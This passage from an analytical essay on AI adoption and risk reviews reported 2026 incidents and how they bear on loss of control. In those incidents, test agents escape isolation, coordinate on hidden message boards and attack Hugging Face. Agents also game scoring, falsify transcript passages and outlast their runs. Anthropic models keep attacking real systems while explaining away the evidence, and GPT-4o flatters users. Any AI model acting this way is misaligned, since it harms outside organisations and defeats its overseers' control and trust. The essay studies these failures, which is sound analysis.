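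Serving customers also takes chips that a lab could use for research, so a surge in use may slow progress at the frontier until the lab can buy more chips with the income. The surge should speed up progress overall if the lab can turn revenue into chips quickly, but a chip shortage would weaken or delay this effect. Investors may also lend against expected sales, which would give the lab money before the new users arrive.

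Use can also supply training data. Self-driving cars improved this way, as better cars could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the question of whether the same holds for AI in general, and whether anyone can build AGI without exposing it to the real world. If AGI does require that exposure, slow adoption would hold back frontier capability too, and a lab would need many customers before it could reach the one-lab scenarios. This would be the best defence of Narayanan and Kapoor's position against those scenarios.

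The evidence so far is mixed. For tasks with checkable answers, a lab can generate practice problems without customers. Experience with real users might help most on open-ended work, where AI still lags. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten and that companies hesitate to share sensitive data with AI developers, so each industry may have to learn separately.

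But a lab that wants AI to do AI research already has the relevant workplace, where its own staff give the agents tasks, correct them and keep the records. Customer data therefore probably matter less for the misalignment cycle than for a system meant to run a factory or a hospital, so slow adoption would probably delay the cycle less than most other scenarios.

Competition for customers gives labs a reason to release models sooner. The number of people using Google's Gemini grew by about 30% between August and November 2025, compared with 5% for ChatGPT, and Google put its newest model into its search engine that December. Customers who pay by use also switch quickly to newer models. Epoch AI found that on OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models, nearly all paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the latest version within two months. A lab that delays a launch for more testing can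 expect to lose sales quickly.

Releasing a model in haste could let flaws through. Narayanan and Kapoor recall, without blaming haste, that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which its developers apparently hadn't expected. An early release also has a safety benefit, because it shortens the period in which only the lab can study the model. Delaying release is therefore worthwhile if the lab would use the extra time for safety testing, but not if it would use the model internally without restrictions.

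Adoption can raise or lower the number of developers. A growing market attracts new companies and lets followers earn money with cheaper models. Public access to a leading model also lets rivals distil it. But customers who prefer the best model send most of their money to the leaders, who can then buy more chips than anyone else. People who run open-weight models on their own machines add to adoption but pay the developer nothing, so a popular open model may not earn enough to fund its successor.

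Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limiting the number of developers, arguing that policies against proliferation concentrate power in a few companies and leave society less able to cope when something goes wrong. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. The argument against limits assumes that society will be able to recover from the worst failures, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the open-source AI they favour could also unleash an uncontrollable superintelligence.

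## Incidents that began inside a lab, and other case reports

Any argument that society can recover from AI failures has to be consistent with past failures, including the serious ones that several leading developers disclosed in 2026. Incident reports help separate the three quantities because they usually identify the system, the organisation that ran it and the people who were using it. A benchmark score or a survey gives only one of these.

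### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. According to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, researchers at several universities and institutes built the tasks from real flaws in widely used software. In each task, an agent has to turn a flaw into a working attack and retrieve a secret piece of text called a flag.

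OpenAI meant most of the agents to work separately and without internet access, but agents found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and attacked other companies' systems in search of help with the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces this behaviour back to training runs in May. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists the warnings that OpenAI missed, including one in late June.

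| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a first note for other agents |
| Late May | An agent reaches the internet, and an OpenAI team notices activity of this kind |
| 27 June | A second team, following up an automated alert, finds traces of the message board |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, repairs the affected service and resumes testing |
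| 8 July | Agents in the new tests set up another message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert, and staff connect the activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI's staff therefore saw signs of trouble at least three times before the attack. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating.

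OpenAI brought in two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from its side. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

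The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from that group. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they had read about ExploitGym online and expected the scoring software to check how they got each flag. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. Early press reports said that the stolen information had improved the agents' scores, but OpenAI later found that it made no difference, because its version of the scoring software never checked the method.

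The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some of them then targeted OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster there. Hugging Face reported the break-in to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI says its products and its customers' data were unaffected.

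### What the attack needed

The model behind most of the attack had no customers, so the attack could have unfolded the same way even if OpenAI had lost every subscriber in June. The attack also didn't require several developers, since the agents ran on one lab's own models.

The attack depended on frontier capability and on heavy internal use. Wijk and colleagues judge that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even running for a very long time. The agents divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to try something that might help the others.

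Delegated authority is harder to rate. OpenAI had given these agents almost none, since most were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents, but they ended up with far more. Anthropic's scale for AI research measures the authority that people grant.

Users and developers did affect the consequences. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, points out that the same behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have done much more damage. The harm an escaped agent can do depends on what people outside the lab have connected to the internet, even if none of them has used the agent.

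Other developers' models also helped the defence. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face ran its own copy of the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. This is a small example of the benefit that opponents of limits on developers have in mind.

Proliferation also makes a repeat more likely. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable hacking ability soon. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the open-weight GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the released models it was compared with on hacking. At that lag, open models would match the July system early in 2027, or somewhat later if that system was ahead of those models. After the attack, OpenAI could quarantine its model's weights, which a developer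 cannot do once it has published them.

OpenAI had also turned off some safeguards that customers' versions have, so that it could measure the models' full ability, and its monitoring of agents' written reasoning did not cover these internal tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions. The danger to an ordinary ChatGPT user is therefore smaller than the July attack suggests.

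The way agents joined the attack resembles Christiano's account of how systems might turn on people together. During the main phase, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly took part, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. One agent stopped because it had no authorisation, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part, and some sabotaged the transfer of private data.

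In Christiano's scenario, each system joins because it expects others to join. That expectation seems to have played a part here, along with a general tendency to help other agents. But nearly all of these agents were copies of one model. Their behaviour is good evidence that copies of a model can fail together, and much weaker evidence about whether systems from different developers would.

### Incidents at other labs

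Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems while looking for a flag. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left the connection open, so these models, unlike OpenAI's agents, did not have to break out of their test environment.

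The models behaved differently once they met real systems:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry, where 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. Its reasoning noted early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then settled on the conclusion that the internet was simulated.
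- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. Other developers have had similar incidents. Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its environment, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

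OpenAI disclosed more cases in September, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while gathering information from US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). At the Department of Education, agents found and used developers' access keys but collected only public data. In a case involving the Securities and Exchange Commission, agents took freely available information and posted it elsewhere on the internet.

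In April, Claude Mythos Preview got out of a restricted test environment and emailed a researcher. This widely reported case is weaker evidence of misalignment because Anthropic had told the model to try to escape, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). But the model also posted details online of what it had done, which is harder to explain by that instruction.

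Pistillo and colleagues describe the year's cases as the first series of real-world "bounded" loss-of-control incidents, and trace all of them to internal deployment. They call an incident bounded if it could do great damage but people can contain it, perhaps at great cost. The actual damage has been far below that level, so the label depends heavily on what could have happened. "Internal" is also a loose description, because Anthropic's tests ran in a partner's environment and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Mythos 5. Still, once models can hack well, people can temporarily lose control of them without wide adoption.

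The incidents at four developers had overlapping causes, so they don't fit the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n, which assumes that each lab adds its own independent chance of failure. Labs test hacking ability with safeguards turned off, and outside testing companies had left internet access open for both Anthropic and Meta. The disclosures were not independent either. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had gone public, so several cases from different months came to light within weeks of each other.

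### Why the cases give no rate

The incident rate depends almost entirely on which tests are counted. Anthropic's first three cases involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched a much wider set of about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. That search found the same four cases, seven runs in all, and nothing else as severe, which lowered the rate to about one in 69 million. At OpenAI, about 58% of the agents that used the message board joined the attack.

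The incident count is also a minimum. Anthropic could reach only two of the three affected organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. A lab that keeps poor records or doesn't search them will report fewer cases than a careful one.

Anthropic's experiments give better information about a model's tendencies because they hold the situation fixed. Anthropic built a simulated version of a hacking test with no legitimate solution and ran several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The decline is encouraging, but 30% is still worrying. The results are also hard to extrapolate, because the newer models caused harm only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

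### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet and used a public chatbot, although its task was supposed to run on a stored, offline copy of the web. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI admitting that its safety case had assumed that the model could not do this and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

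The public learned of the pause several days later, hours after OpenAI disclosed the government website cases. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an earlier pause that summer, when the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release.

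The September pause lasted eleven days, which equals about 0.4 points on Epoch's index at a rate of 14 points a year. It mattered more for internal use, because the lab's strongest models stopped working with tools altogether. No survey of firms or the public would have detected any of this.

### When only the users changed

The US government caused almost the opposite change in June. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came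 from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

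Outside use of the two models fell to zero almost at once, and Fable 5 stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks. The models' weights did not change, so Anthropic's frontier capability did not fall, and the number of developers with comparable systems stayed the same. As Anthropic describes it, the order did not prevent the company's American employees from using the models. Overall user adoption did not have to fall much either, because customers could switch to Anthropic's other models and still count as AI users.

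The order could not affect systems without customers. On 12 June, nobody outside OpenAI knew that an agent in the company's internal training had reached the internet more than two weeks earlier. The shutdown does show how quickly a government can withdraw a model that runs only on its developer's servers. This ability is a safeguard in the wide-use scenarios.

The scale of an earlier failure depended on how many people used the model. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. The new version flattered people excessively, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to reverse the update three days later.

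In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard test results looked good and trial users seemed to like it. The case is a small example of Christiano's "You get what you measure", since the system got better at earning approval while becoming less helpful.

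This failure would have done little harm in a lab, but ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time. Neither a jump in capability nor a new developer caused it. As an invented example, suppose that one user in ten million came to serious harm during a week of such flattery. A trial with 50,000 people would have about a 0.5% chance of including a case, while 500 million users would include about 50. A lab can easily miss such a rare harm before release.

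### Disclosure by choice

The public knows about most of the 2026 incidents because companies chose to reveal them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to report critical safety incidents, but only those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, said the version New York's legislature passed would have required disclosure and that lobbying by OpenAI and others led to the weaker final text.

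A threshold based on damage works poorly for incidents in a lab. The July attack caused limited harm, but it revealed that isolation had been failing for weeks at a company about to train more capable systems. A regulator who wants early warning needs to hear about failures of control, however little damage they cause.

Companies' own records also differ. Pistillo and colleagues cite a Fortune report that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. Reporting of this kind puts open labs at a disadvantage, because the lab that searches hardest for incidents appears to have the worst-behaved models.

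Jackson and Ford object that OpenAI also chose its investigators and decided what they could see. Three people had six days on site to study more than a thousand long transcripts. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although some of the attacking agents had run on that model. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and gave them no access to the research model. The investigators took no payment and said their report noted anything else important to their conclusions that OpenAI had removed. Their account is probably reliable on the week they studied, but it does not establish how the behaviour arose in training. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for its own cases, including an initial eight weeks and access to employees who are allowed to share confidential information.

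### Whether the systems "went rogue"

In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, co-written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) denies that these incidents involve rogue AI at all. Archer argues that the idea of rogue AI is contradictory because it imagines a system intelligent enough to overpower humanity but unable to notice that it is carrying out a command in an absurd way. A truly general intelligence, on this argument, would stop and ask what the command was for. Language models, in Archer's view, only continue a "plot" set in motion by earlier text, and they can't depart from it when events stop making sense. On this reading, the Hugging Face attack shows a limit of AI's intelligence, though Archer still considers such systems dangerous.

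The incident records partly support this. Most of OpenAI's agents pursued a test score to absurd lengths, and Mythos 5 kept explaining away signs that it was on the real internet. But other agents questioned the plan. Several read the message board and left, and Anthropic's research model checked whether its surroundings were real and stopped when it decided they were. Anthropic warns that this may have been luck, because the model usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from the same point. A defender of the essay could say that the agents that stopped were only continuing a different plot, but then it is hard to say what behaviour would count against the theory.

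Another explanation is poor engineering. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that software isolation of this kind is notoriously insecure, and that nuclear plants often disconnect critical systems physically. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases, seeing them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. After closer study, it now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

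Its strongest evidence comes from rerunning Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with different clues about whether the internet was real. Clearer clues made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. A simple mistake about its surroundings would not explain this. Better isolation would have prevented the damage, but not the model's tendency to continue despite signs that the internet was real.

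The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, considers the attack a textbook example of an AI pursuing success at its task in ways its creators never intended. On this view, misalignment doesn't require a secret plan or a wish for freedom. Both sides think the agents took their assigned task too far, and they disagree mainly about whether the problem will go away as systems become more capable.

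The main reason not to infer that a takeover would follow is that the agents' aims were limited. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its four cases and no attempts to evade oversight. By contrast, at least 20% of the OpenAI agents that investigators studied expressed interest in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsified passages. But their reasoning was always about fooling the automated scoring, not people. The attack on Hugging Face had also slowed by 12 July, partly because many of the agents leading it had reached the end of their runs.

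One of the three investigators was less reassured and, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The worry is reasonable, since a future group of agents with more time and better judgement might leave fewer traces. But a system that works hard to pass a test is different from one that works to survive the test or to shape its successor. Some of OpenAI's agents did leave code that would report back after their own runs ended, but only to tell the other agents how the scoring worked.
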